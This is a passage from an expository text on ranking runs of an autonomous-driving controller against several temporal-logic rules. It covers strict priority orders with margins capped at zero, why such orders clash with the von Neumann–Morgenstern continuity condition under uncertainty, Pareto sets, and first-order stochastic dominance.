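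An engineer can also rank the rules by priority. Runs are then compared by how badly each breaks the most important rule, by the second rule only if they tie on the first, and so on. In the blocked-road example, the path that leaves the lane wins if avoiding the blocked area comes first. Mehdipour and colleagues mention related work in linear temporal logic, a logic without signal values, where planners look for the least violation when they can't satisfy every rule. Those methods use numerical priority weights, which differ from a strict ranking because enough violation of a light rule can outweigh a small violation of a heavy one.

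Ranking the rules in strict order of priority requires no exchange rate between their margins, and changing units or cubing the margins doesn't affect the result. But every satisfied margin has to be capped at 0. If the engineer compared full margins on the first rule, two real drives would almost never tie, so the other rules would almost never matter. With the cap, all drives that satisfy the first rule tie on it, and the engineer compares them on the next rule.

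A strict order among rules also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain, because no gain on a lower rule justifies even a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of breaking the top one. A car that puts "never collide" first would therefore have to stay parked. Such a preference violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, which requires, roughly, that a small enough chance of a bad outcome be acceptable for a sufficiently better one. Most people who drive accept such chances every day, so a strict order is implausible for choosing policies, though it is plausible for comparing finished drives.

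The most cautious alternative is to leave some pairs of drives unranked. If one drive is at least as good as another on every requirement at every moment, every rule in the first table of trade-offs ranks it at least as high. If neither drive meets this condition, an engineer can report all the drives that no other drive beats in this way, which form a Pareto set like the one for errors in value and time.

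Random systems allow a similar comparison of whole distributions. Suppose controller A is at least as likely as controller B to exceed a score of $c$, for every number $c$. Then A has at least as high an average for every function of the score that never decreases, including the raw score, its cube, its $\tanh$ and any capped version, and A's satisfaction probability is also at least as high. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. An engineer can check it by plotting the two distributions from simulated runs. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, since P is more likely to exceed 0 and Q is more likely to exceed 5, so the choice between them depends on what those scores are worth.
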